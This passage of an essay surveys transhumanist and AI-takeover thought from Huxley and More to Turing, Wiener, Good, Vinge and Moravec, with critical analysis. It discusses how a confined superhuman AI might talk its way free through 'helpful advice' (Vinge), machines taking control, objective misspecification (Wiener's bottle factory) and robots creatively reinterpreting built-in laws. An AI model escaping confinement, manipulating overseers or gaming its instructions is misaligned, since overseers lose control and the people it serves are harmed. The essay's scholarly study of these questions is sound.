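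The argument conflates affecting the future of life on earth with directing it. Human beings do affect it, but much of the effect is an unintended result of millions of people pursuing their own purposes. Directing evolution would require someone to decide what counts as an improvement. Humanity as a whole cannot meet and make that decision, so in practice some people would have to decide for others.

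Huxley's record shows the kind of decision he had in mind. He was vice-president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1937 to 1944 and became its president in 1959, two years after publishing the essay, serving until 1962. Eugenics is the attempt to improve a population's heredity by influencing who has children. Huxley attacked Nazi racial theories in *We Europeans*, a 1935 book he wrote with the anthropologist A. C. Haddon, but he still supported eugenics. In a 1946 pamphlet on the purpose of UNESCO, he conceded that a radical eugenic policy would be politically impossible for many years, but he wanted the organisation to inform the public so that people might eventually consider one. In a 1962 lecture, he recommended inseminating women with sperm from donors chosen for their superior qualities.

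This history counts against the claim that humanity can improve itself as a whole. Haldane's student took for granted that some people are "less desirable" parents, and Huxley, a humane man who had studied the abuses of the 1930s, still believed that experts could recognise superior ones. A programme to improve the species needs a standard of human quality, and those who set it are likely to favour people like themselves. Later transhumanists tried to avoid this problem by leaving each decision to the person whose body or mind would change. The history does not refute transhumanism, because a woman who wants to repair her own failing memory is not a eugenicist, and her wish has the same merits whoever else has held it.

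### FM-2030

The Iranian-American futurist FM-2030 (1930–2000) took the idea from scientific essays into ordinary life. He chose his name partly because he hoped to celebrate his hundredth birthday in 2030. In the 1960s he taught at the New School for Social Research in New York and gathered a group of optimists called the UpWingers, a name that distinguished them from both the political left and right. Bostrom quotes a passage in which FM-2030 calls geneticists, biologists, cosmonauts and science-fiction writers the "new revolutionaries" and says that their goals go far beyond the most radical ideologies of the old order.

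Bernal thought the change could begin only after a surgical breakthrough, but FM-2030 thought his "transitional humans" were already living it. Bostrom reports that FM-2030 recognised them by signs such as prostheses, constant travel, androgyny, and rejection of religion and traditional family values. None of the signs Bostrom reports involves intelligent machines.

### Max More and the Extropian principles

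Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, defined transhumanism in his 1990 essay "Transhumanism: Toward a Futurist Philosophy" as a class of philosophies of life that aim to continue and speed up "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form". The full definition, which *What is Transhumanism?* reproduces, calls for doing this through science and technology, to be guided by "life-promoting principles and values". An online *Transhumanist FAQ* contrasts Huxley's formula, "man remaining man", with More's definition, which does not require anyone to remain human.

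The essay was also about religion. More thought that religions had given people meaning and purpose but had held back intelligence and progress, and he wanted a philosophy that supplied the purpose without the faith. He called his own version Extropianism, after "extropy", a word coined as the opposite of entropy. It stands for the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, sets out seven principles:

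- Perpetual Progress: seek more intelligence and wisdom and an indefinite lifespan, remove the limits on what a person can become, and expand into the universe without end.
- Self-Transformation: keep improving oneself morally, intellectually and physically, by means that range from critical thinking to changes in the brain.
- Practical Optimism: expect a better future and work for it now, without waiting for God or the state to provide it.
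- Intelligent Technology: use technology to overcome the limits of biology and culture, as a means to a better life and never for its own sake.
- Open Society: protect free speech and experiment, spread power widely, and prefer exchange to compulsion.
- Self-Direction: decide for oneself how to change or whether to stay the same, take responsibility for the result, and respect the same freedom in others.
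- Rational Thinking: prefer reason to faith, and keep every belief open to criticism, including these principles.

A 1995 version of the Extropian Principles had only five principles. One of them, Spontaneous Order, praised the free market as a system that uses more knowledge than any group of experts could gather. By 1998 More had replaced it with Open Society, which allows for several kinds of economy. Bostrom takes this change as a sign that More was distancing himself from libertarianism. In a cover story on the movement, The Observer (1995) found the ideas of Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek alongside comic books, T-shirts and a special handshake.

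More's argument for becoming posthuman begins with reason. If no belief has authority because of its age or origin, then calling death or forgetfulness "natural", or God's will, is no reason to accept it. Evolution gave people their limits, and urges towards hostility and fear that many would rather not have, but it also gave them the ability to examine those limits and find ways past them. Self-direction means that each person decides how to use that ability, judging what would be an improvement in his own case and taking the risk. Someone who keeps choosing improvements as technology gets better will eventually no longer be human in body or abilities.

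More's principle of Perpetual Progress pushes people towards posthumanity because it treats more intelligence and longer life as always worth having. Reason and self-direction remove an objection to changing and establish a right to choose, but a careful reasoner may still choose to stay as he is, as More expressly allows. More presents Perpetual Progress as an attitude Extropians share and says that he is not offering the principles as absolute truths, so a reader can think that eighty good years are enough without making an error of logic.

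Self-direction is also harder to apply to changes in the mind. More describes the self as a bundle of desires and "subpersonalities" among which a person has to choose. But the drugs and implants he looks forward to would alter those desires, and perhaps the faculty for choosing among them. He knew of this difficulty, and wrote his 1995 doctoral thesis on identity, continuity and transformation.

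More's politics are nearly the opposite of Bernal's. Bernal wanted scientists to govern and could picture them managing a contented population without its knowledge, while More has "no use for the technocratic idea of coercive central control". Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, observes that since the Enlightenment people have combined the hope of improving humanity through science with every kind of political ideology. Bernal's zoo is still a problem for More. If a tenth of the population freely became a thousand times more capable, the rest would depend on the goodwill of much stronger neighbours, even though nobody had coerced them. More says people should deal with one another by trade and not domination, but trade protects the weaker party only as long as it has something the stronger one wants.

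Artificial intelligence has a modest place in the principles, coming tenth in a list of fifteen technologies that will speed up the transformation. More expects people to develop alongside their machines and eventually incorporate them into themselves in a "posthuman synthesis". Yet the first ten books on his reading list include Moravec's *Mind Children*, which forecasts that robots will take over from people, though More adds that he does not necessarily agree with everything in the books he recommends. In his introduction, he calls humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence", a description a successionist could also accept.

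### Replacement by degrees

The attraction of this position over replacement is that people alive now can benefit from it. Bernal's injured physiologist chooses the cylinder and, if he survives the operation, enjoys the extra centuries. People displaced by a machine designed from scratch may not have agreed to it and may gain nothing. People who alter themselves one step at a time can also watch what happens to the first volunteers and stop if it goes badly. They start with human attachments and purposes, whereas the builders of a new mind must choose its purposes and may choose badly.

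Bernal's ending shows how merging could still amount to a slow replacement. No step in his story kills anyone or goes against anyone's wishes, yet by the end nothing human is left except, he says, the spirit. Bernal writes that "in achieving it we become different; becoming different we desire something new." Consent in such a story is therefore weaker than it looks, because a patient agrees only to the next operation, and the person who agrees to the tenth has desires that the first nine helped to form.

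He saw no harm in this, and remarked that an educated Athenian would hardly have thought modern civilisation a worthy result of his efforts. Growing up is similar. A child of six does not want what she will want at forty, yet few people would say that the adult has replaced her. But the child's parents have grown up and can tell her that it is worth doing, while the first person to have half her brain exchanged will have no one who can tell her that.

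Competition may also make the steps hard to refuse, as it did for Butler's manufacturers. A clerk with an ordinary memory may have to replace it once his colleagues have replaced theirs, and then his next slowest part becomes the obstacle. If living tissue is always the slowest part, the process stops only when none remains, and the result is a being that an engineer could have built directly. It would differ in its history, having developed through a series of people who each remembered being the one before. Whether that is enough for the original person to have survived is a separate question about identity.

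The case for remaking people is therefore much stronger for some changes than for others. Someone who wants to see infrared light can understand the change beforehand and have the device removed if she dislikes it. She cannot do the same with Bernal's compound mind, because she might no longer exist as a separate person who could decide to leave it.

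## Machines that outstrip their makers: Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge

Bernal wrote before anyone had built an electronic computer, and he assumed that brains would still do the thinking. Between 1951 and 1993, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge considered what would happen if machines did it instead. All four were mathematicians. During the Second World War, Turing and Good worked together as codebreakers at Bletchley Park, where they played chess and talked about intelligent machines. None of the four thought people could count on staying in charge of such machines, though their reasons differed.

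### Turing's heretical theory

Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) was a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. He proposed a machine that would start out knowing little and learn as a child does. A teacher would have two keys, one representing pleasure and the other pain, and the machine would record its actions and their results.

Turing then asked his listeners to assume that such machines were possible and to consider the consequences. He thought that once the method started working, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

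Long life and conversation do not by themselves put machines ahead, because libraries and universities preserve much of what people learn before they die, and scientists also sharpen their wits on one another. The machines would need to learn faster or forget less than a whole human society. Turing also gave no reason why cleverer machines would end up in control. A clever adviser may have no power if nobody has to take the advice. In another BBC talk that year, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Even then, he said, the species should feel "greatly humbled", as it would if the pig or the rat overtook it.

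It is hard to tell how seriously Turing meant this. He predicted opposition from intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs, and reassured them that they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called the ending "comic-strip stuff". Some scholars read it as satire of intellectuals who cared more about their position than about thinking for themselves. The Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, one of Turing's public opponents, had warned in a 1949 lecture that the idea of thinking machines served harmful political dogmas and eroded religious belief. On the satirical reading, Turing was telling such men that machines would turn their work into routine and make them ordinary people. He also hoped that machines taught by individuals, rather than by governments or companies, would spread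 power more widely.

The satirical reading explains why Turing singled out intellectuals when the whole species was supposed to be losing control. It also fits his choice of *Erewhon*, whose author had called the idea absurd. However, machines that take control of everyone do not spread power more widely, so on this reading the sentence about control has to be an exaggeration. Turing was still serious that such machines could exist. He made similar arguments every year from 1947 to 1951, and even scholars who stress his humour think he believed this. The talks are therefore good evidence that he expected machines to be able to surpass people, but weaker evidence that he expected them to take control.

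### Wiener's bottle factory

Wiener was less interested in whether machines would become cleverer than people. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many inferred from this belief that people could always interfere with a machine, and so dismissed Butler's predictions. Wiener replied that machines in Butler's day supplied only power, but the new ones also did some thinking and communicating.

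His main evidence was IBM's program for playing checkers (draughts). A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces each side has and how freely they can move, then picks the move with the highest total. IBM's program also stopped from time to time to review past games and work out which weights went with winning. Its programmer had chosen the factors but not the strategy that resulted. After 10 to 20 hours of this learning, the program could beat him, although it was still clumsy at finishing off a won game.

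Wiener worried that people would understand their machines too late, though he accepted that they could probably understand any machine they made eventually. A driver who needs a minute to notice a wall will hit it, however good his brakes are. Wiener compared people who understand too late to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. An off switch is similarly useless to an operator who does not know when to press it.

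A machine with the wrong purpose can do great damage while working perfectly. Wiener imagined an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum production and goes bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined engineers using war games to train a machine for nuclear war, because real wars could not supply enough examples without wiping out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by the game's rules and destroy the country. Wiener compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He urged engineers to give a fast machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

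Wiener also drew a warning from slavery. Masters want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but, he wrote, "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He thought that many clever Greek slaves must have ended up directing their duller Roman owners. This argument is less convincing than the bottle factory example. The Greek slaves had wishes of their own before anyone enslaved them, and Wiener did not show that a machine would acquire any merely by becoming intelligent. The bottle factory example does not depend on the machine having wishes, since it bankrupts its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do.

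### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program Wiener had used as evidence, published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In extracts from it in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out nothing that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He says any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from those by following the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that human beings have no more will than machines do.

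Samuel's reply works best against the comparison with slaves, since a machine without a will cannot resent its owner or plot against him. But it does not answer the bottle factory example, because the order to make as many bottles as possible is the owner's own intention, which he specified in advance but badly. Samuel's subsidiary intentions could even make matters worse, since a machine that must maximise production might work out that it should buy up all the sand in the district, which the owner never intended. Samuel's choice between magic and a mechanical view of human beings would not have troubled Turing, who saw no magic in people and still expected machines to think.

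Samuel returned to the quarrel in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981), a comment on a 1952 paper by Wiener. He praised the paper as level-headed and pointed out that Wiener had underestimated computers. Samuel added that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and had died too soon to see that his fears were largely unjustified.

Wiener had been worried for longer than this account suggests. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* describes an article he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949, which the newspaper never printed. In it he predicted that machines would do what people asked for rather than what they should have asked for. The 1952 paper that Samuel praised also attributes the danger to human stupidity, which machines would put into material form, rather than to any will of their own. Wiener's central fear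 therefore seems to have stayed much the same. The good record of computers up to 1981 is weak evidence against it, because people had put very few learning machines in charge of anything important.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Wiener's machines could be dangerous without being very intelligent, but Good was interested in what would happen once a machine became intelligent enough to do its designers' work. He first described this in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a paper on simple networks of artificial nerve cells that learn to recognise patterns. He wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, at which point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on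 how the machines handled the problem, so Good thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

The famous version comes from a longer paper, based on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965, states the argument in three sentences. Written out in full, with the assumptions that Good left unstated, it goes like this:

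1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine is therefore a better designer than the people who designed it, so it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, and from one machine to the next, ability at design rises at least as fast as the difficulty of designing the next machine.
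5. The machines have the time, materials and motive to continue.
6. Machine intelligence therefore increases rapidly and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good mentioned a challenge to the fifth premise from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself by gradually acquiring new equipment until nobody would recognise it.

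The third premise has a gap, because Good compared his machine with "any man however clever", but thousands of engineers would have worked on its design, using tools and knowledge that other people had built up over decades. A machine could be better than each of them and still be worse than all of them together. Many copies of the machine, conferring with one another like Turing's machines, might match the whole group, but Good expected even one to be extremely expensive.

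### Whether ability keeps up with difficulty

The fourth premise is the weakest, and the claim of an "explosion" depends on it. A better designer makes faster progress on the same problem, but the problems may get harder as the easy improvements are used up.

Suppose that each new machine is twice as good at design as the last, but each redesign is one and a half times as hard as the one before. If the first redesign takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. Each redesign takes a quarter less time than the previous one, so any number of them would fit within four years. In practice some physical limit would stop the series, but it might do so only after the machines had gone far beyond any human being.

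If each redesign is three times as hard as the one before, the second takes eighteen months, the third more than two years and the tenth about 38 years. All ten take 113 years. The machines in this example satisfy every premise except the fourth, and they eventually become a thousand times better at design, but too slowly for anyone to call it an explosion. If difficulty and ability both double each time, every redesign takes a year, and ability grows at 100 per cent a year.

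Good had no measurements to show which example is closer to the truth, and the nearest he came to an argument was a remark about cost. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that they could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. This concerns only the first step beyond human intelligence, not later ones. In the same paper, Good noted that a whale's brain has about three times as many nerve cells as a human's, and joked that some whales might be ultraintelligent. If they are not, extra components are not enough for ultraintelligence, and much depends on how the components are organised.

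Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be a vast artificial neural network, because the brain does far more things at once than a computer, even though a computer's pulses might be a million times faster. The network's parts might communicate by tiny radios, with more exact tuning for stronger connections. The machine would learn from experience and reward, and it would be taught much like a child. It would also need ordinary language, so that its teacher could instruct it quickly and it could later instruct the teacher. Good was confident that later machines would follow, but said he could not guess what principles they would use, because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

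If the fourth premise is false, machines may still overtake people, but slowly. The slower pace would matter a great deal for control, because engineers with years between one machine and the next could study what they had built and correct their mistakes. In an explosion, they would have the problem Wiener described and would understand each machine only after it had built its successor.

### The docile machine and its price

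Good thought people would not have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. But they could trust its advice only if it was already docile, in which case they would have solved the most difficult part of the problem. A machine that was not docile could give equally convincing advice. The advice might still help if people could check it independently, as a student can check a proof he could never have found. Good did not discuss how they would do this.

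He then tried to work out what the machine would be worth. Someone named Carter had estimated the value to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million, and Good took this as his unit. He thought it might not be extravagant to value an ultraintelligent machine at a million keynes, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes to build it. The sum is simple:

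- One keynes is £100,000 million, or £10¹¹.
- The machine is worth a million keynes, or £10¹⁷.
- The money available is a thousandth of a keynes, which is £100 million, or £10⁸.
- The project breaks even if its chance of success is 10⁸ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

One online transcription gives Good's own figure for the required chance as "108", with a note to check the superscript. The figure cannot be 10⁸, since no probability is greater than one. If the printed paper has 10⁻⁸, Good set the required chance ten times higher than his other figures imply.

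The result depends much more on whether the machine's value is positive or negative, which Good said was uncertain. He acknowledged "the opposite possibility, that the human race will become redundant". Suppose a bad machine would do as much harm as a good one would do good. If a successful project has a 90 per cent chance of producing a good machine, it is worth 0.8 of a million keynes on average, and the break-even chance hardly changes. If good and bad machines are equally likely, success is worth nothing on average and no expenditure is justified. If a bad machine is more likely, every increase in the chance of success makes the project worse. If losing humanity would be nine times as bad as a good machine would be beneficial, success has positive value on average only if the machine is more than 90 per cent likely to be good.

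Good's calculation therefore shows only that the project is worth its cost if people can make the machine safe. He was also aware of other moral problems, such as whether a machine could feel pain and whether its owners should dismantle it when it became obsolete.

### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good nevertheless began the 1965 paper by saying that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". If humanity will probably destroy itself without help, it has less to lose by taking a chance on the machine. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat connects the sentence with the Cold War and with Good's wartime experience, when computing machines had helped defeat a mortal enemy. In a chapter for a 1962 book, Good had also suggested that intelligent machines could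 give useful political and economic advice. He thought they would need to, because they would cause unemployment and, by eliminating disease, overpopulation.

According to Barrat, Good later changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. Writing in the third person, Good said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He also wrote that international competition makes it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people are lemmings. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony. After Good died in 2009, Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant and friend.

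This account rests on one unpublished document, which Barrat quotes in a book warning about artificial intelligence. But the quotation is specific, and Pendleton had told Barrat about the change of mind before she found the document. When Virginia Tech, Good's university, reissued the 1965 article in 2005, the opening sentence still contained the word "survival", according to the library's record. A reprint would be expected to keep the original wording, so this does not show that Good had changed his mind back.

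Good had already raised the technical questions in 1959 and 1965, when he asked whether the machines would have the right aims and be docile. By 1998 he was pessimistic because he thought that rivalry between countries would keep people from stopping even if they saw the danger. Butler had made the same point about rival manufacturers.

### Vinge and the end of prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the argument its best-known name, the Singularity. He first wrote about it in the magazine *Omni* in 1983 and presented a full essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. In it, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards (Vinge, 1993). He called this point a Singularity because he thought humans could not predict what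 would happen beyond it.

Vinge's difficulty was partly professional. He was a novelist trying to write about the future, and an author cannot describe the plans of a character much cleverer than himself. Some outcomes may still be predictable. A beginner who plays a chess champion cannot foresee the champion's moves but can be fairly sure of losing. Similarly, if people knew what superhuman minds wanted, they might foresee the outcome without knowing how it would come about.

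Vinge described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Engineers build computers that are conscious and more intelligent than people.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as a superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

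Good's argument begins with a machine that engineers build on purpose, but only the first of Vinge's four routes requires one. In the last two, human beings become the superior intelligence, as Bernal and More had hoped. Vinge thought all four depended on better computer hardware, though the biological route did so only indirectly.

Vinge accepted Good's account of the runaway but criticised him for not following it to its most disturbing conclusion. He thought Good's machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that governments could prevent the runaway, even if they all feared it, because automation gives such an advantage in business and war that a country which banned it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

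### Why Vinge doubted confinement

Vinge doubted that people could control a machine by confining it so that it could only answer questions. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited communication with the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoners. He had little doubt that within a few years of their own time, the prisoners could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

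At that ratio, a year for the prisoner lasts about 32 seconds for the masters. If they take a day to consider one piece of advice, the prisoner has more than 2,700 years to prepare the next. Wiener worried about the same gap in speed, but here the faster party has its own reasons for using it.

Still, a prisoner who knows nothing about his guards cannot learn what would persuade them merely by thinking for 2,700 years, and the guards can ignore him. They could make the prison very secure by telling him little and never acting on what he says, but then they would get nothing from him. Whoever confines a useful machine wants a new drug or a better engine from it, and has to build what it describes without fully understanding it. Vinge's thought experiment shows that a prison becomes less secure as its owner makes more use of the prisoner, though it does not prove that every such prison would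 fail.

Vinge described a mind that is only faster than ours as weakly superhuman. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might live through a thousand years of a dog's life without reaching any human insight. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours as ours differs from the dog's, and he expected confinement to be even less effective against it. The distinction also weakens Turing's point about machines that never die, since a longer life does not by itself lead to better ideas.

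The alternative to confining a machine is to build rules into its mind, as in Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that cannot harm people. Vinge found the idea attractive but expected that rules strict enough to work would also make a machine less capable, so competition would favour whoever built one without them. This depends on how much the rules reduce the machine's ability. Brakes also limit a car, but people drive faster with them, and buyers might likewise prefer a machine they could trust.

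### Amplified humans

Vinge doubted both methods of control, so he wanted more research on what he called intelligence amplification, using computers to make people more intelligent. He thought this would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making the human brain. He also hoped it would let people become their own successors, so that the new minds would at least remember where they had come from.

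Vinge's modest proposals included chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and his more ambitious ones included direct connections between computers and the nervous system. He thought that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test.

Good had also expected people and machines to work closely together, but only until someone built an ultraintelligent machine. In such a team, he wrote, the machine contributes speed and accuracy while the person contributes imagination. But he added that much of the imagination in chess can be reduced to routine, because a master finds by habit what an amateur has to invent. If the same is true of other work, the person's share will shrink as programmers turn more of it into routine. The team will keep improving even after the person contributes nothing and merely owns the machine.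 Connecting the person's brain directly to the computer would not change this unless the brain improved as quickly as the machine.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building artificial intelligence, but he admitted that he could not show this. A reader of his draft pointed out that amplification could create a sinister elite. Human beings evolved in deadly competition with one another, and someone whose intelligence had multiplied a thousand times would still have the temper and ambitions he started with. Builders can at least try to choose a new machine's purposes, which nobody could do for the first amplified person.

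## Robots as humanity's children: Moravec and Minsky

Vinge wanted people to keep up with their machines but doubted that they could, whereas Hans Moravec expected people to fall behind and welcomed this. Moravec (born 1948) built robots at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, so he knew how little they could do. In *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile of him for *Wired*, he recalls spending most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to cross a room. By 1979 it succeeded three times out of four, but it took five hours to travel 90 feet. He was confident because the cost of computing power was falling, which he thought would make robots as intelligent as people by about 2040.

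The computer scientist Edward Fredkin, in Pamela McCorduck's history of artificial intelligence, *Machines Who Think* (1979), and the astronomer Robert Jastrow, in *The Enchanted Loom* (1981), had already described machines as the next stage of evolution. Moravec (1978) argued in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* that robots would have an overwhelming advantage in space, because they can do without air and tolerate radiation and extreme temperatures. He wrote that people might keep up, "but only by profoundly changing ourselves". He was then describing a competition, but ten years later, in *Mind Children*, he called the winners humanity's "artificial progeny" and supported the phrase with a theory of inheritance.

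### The genetic takeover

The theory begins with what one generation passes to the next. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, says that about a billion bits of information in DNA control a human being's growth. For most of the history of life, offspring inherited little else. Then animals evolved nervous systems that could learn. Moravec calls learning a faster kind of evolution, because an animal can try out a new habit without growing a new body for it. But what an animal learned died with it until animals began to copy one another and people began to talk. Writing, printing and computers then allowed knowledge to outlast anyone who had it, so people inherit culture from everybody as well as genes from their parents.

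Culture still needs human bodies, because people have to learn, use and teach it. But Moravec observes in *Mind Children* that machines do more of this work every year. He expects them to eventually "handle their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Human DNA would then be "out of a job", because culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next.

A bread recipe, which isn't passed on through genes, illustrates his point. It was once kept only in bakers' heads, and later in books as well. A modern bread factory stores part of it in the settings of its ovens. People still repair the ovens and improve the recipe. Once machines can do both, and can also build the next ovens, the recipe will survive with or without people.

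Moravec called this change a genetic takeover, a term he took from the Glasgow chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's unusual theory of how life began. Cairns-Smith thought DNA was too complicated to have been the first carrier of heredity, and proposed tiny clay crystals instead. If a growing crystal repeats its own irregularities and then breaks up, the pieces can pass the pattern on. In his account, organic molecules stuck to the clay, and some of them helped it grow. These molecules became more elaborate until they could copy themselves without the clay. *Life's Crystal Code* traces part of the idea to Bernal, who suggested in 1949 that clay might have brought life's first molecules together.

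Moravec presented his version in September 1987 at a workshop on artificial life in Los Alamos, where Cairns-Smith gave a talk about clay. In *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM*, Yaeger (1987) described Moravec as nervous and funny, although the audience missed the jokes. The talk became a chapter, *Human Culture* (Moravec, 1989), in a book edited by the workshop's organiser, Christopher Langton.

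### Whether the parallel holds

The clay theory has little support. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Cairns-Smith himself cheerfully acknowledged having no hard evidence for it. Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of other writers' comments, quotes the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who rejected the theory because nobody had convincingly shown that clay crystals have heredity. The physicist Paul Davies also found very little experimental evidence, but he considered the principle of a takeover sound whatever the first organisms were made of. Moravec needs only that principle, but if clay never carried heredity, he loses his best example of one kind of inheritance developing inside another and then replacing it.

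Some writers deny that culture can ever discard genes. The blog On Memetics quotes their argument that genes shape the brains that learn culture. If culture led people to have fewer surviving children, natural selection would favour brains that were more careful about what they learned, so genes would keep culture "on a leash". The blogger replies that Cairns-Smith had shown how takeovers could happen, but a conjecture about clay cannot settle the matter. A better reply is that genes constrain culture only through human brains, and natural selection on human beings cannot change how a machine learns. The argument therefore supports Moravec's view that culture depends on people as long as it is mostly in their heads, but it does not apply after that.

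A larger difficulty is that culture might stop needing people without getting rid of them. Moravec writes that DNA will have "lost the evolutionary race", but people and machines are in a race only if they need the same limited resources. In *Memetic Takeover*, a later defence of Moravec's idea, Tyler adds this missing step by saying that genes and memes (Richard Dawkins's word for units of culture that people copy from one another) share an environment and will compete for its resources. That is plausible for land and energy on Earth, but less obvious for robots in the asteroid belt, where Moravec expected many of them to go.

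The parallel also fits badly with the idea that the machines would be humanity's children. Dawkins, whom Tyler quotes on Cairns-Smith's theory, points out that if DNA replaced an earlier carrier of heredity, "no trace" of the earlier one remains in living things, so organic life would have inherited nothing from clay. Moravec could answer that human genes correspond to clay in his version, and that culture, which is already ours, survives. He does think of a person as having two halves, genes and what the mind has learned, and he regrets that the genes survive in the person's relatives while most of the learning is lost.

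Much of culture makes sense only because of the bodies that genes build. Robots could perfectly preserve bread recipes, lullabies, funeral rites and most jokes but have no use for them. Mathematics and engineering would be useful to almost any intelligent machine, so they are the parts of human culture most likely to stay in use after a takeover. A reader who cares mainly about the growth of knowledge may find that a good inheritance, but someone who cares about family life or music has less reason to think the machines would carry on what matters to her.

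### Pensions for the human race

In *Mind Children*, Moravec expects that the human race will be "swept away by the tide of cultural change". People who disliked the prospect could join the machines by uploading their minds. He admits in *After Life* that long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it listening to machines describe their discoveries in "baby-talk". But he expects that uploading would not preserve individuals for long, because uploaded minds would exchange so many memories that each would eventually remember mostly other people's experiences.

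During the next few years, Moravec thought more about the people who would stay as they were. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) begins with a scenario in which robots run the farms and factories, and people earn their living by entertaining one another. People pay the factories for food, but the factories pay no wages and the robots don't pay for entertainment, so the money collects in the factories. In the extreme case, the robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

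James Albus, an automation specialist at the American National Bureau of Standards, had proposed giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec suggests using the pension system. The government would tax robot companies and gradually lower the retirement age to birth. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told the interviewer, the artist and writer Dike Blair, that he favoured redistribution "despite my free-market reflexes", because there is no point in paying people to work harder when they cannot match the machines. He thought people would enjoy being idle. Hunter-gatherers could live for several days on an afternoon's fishing or berry-picking, and the citizens of Kuwait and Switzerland seemed content to let foreigners do the unpleasant work.

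The pensions would depend on people keeping the vote and robots never getting it. Moravec expected few qualms about keeping even very superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. He proposed writing company law into the robots' motives, much like Asimov's laws of robotics. Companies that obeyed the law would have to suppress any that broke it, and large companies would have to split up before they became too powerful.

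Moravec points out that worker ants and self-sacrificing mothers serve others without anyone forcing them, which is a good answer to Wiener's argument that an intelligent slave will not stay obedient. However, he admits that robot companies might find "creative interpretations" of their laws, which would need a period of adjustment. This is the same problem as in Wiener's bottle factory, except that the managers would be far more intelligent than the people who wrote their instructions. When Platt objected that the system of laws and police seemed unstable, Moravec agreed and said that designing the machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever does.

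Moravec thought anyone who wanted more than a healthy, improved human body would have to leave Earth, because he feared that people who turned themselves into powerful robots might trample the planet by accident. As a compromise, they would give up their legal status as human beings, along with their income, their vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive complete freedom and enough money to set up a home in space. Bernal also divided humanity into altered people who leave and unaltered people who stay, but he imagined the altered people managing the others without their knowledge, whereas Moravec wanted the unaltered people to write the laws.

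In space, these former humans would meet the research divisions of companies that had gone bankrupt on Earth. Moravec calls both groups "Exes". The companies' abandoned machines would keep redesigning themselves with no voters to supervise them, and the laws built into them would gradually matter less. If an Ex fell behind its neighbours, they would probably take over its material, energy and useful thoughts. Moravec thinks this might routinely happen to people who waited too long before leaving Earth.

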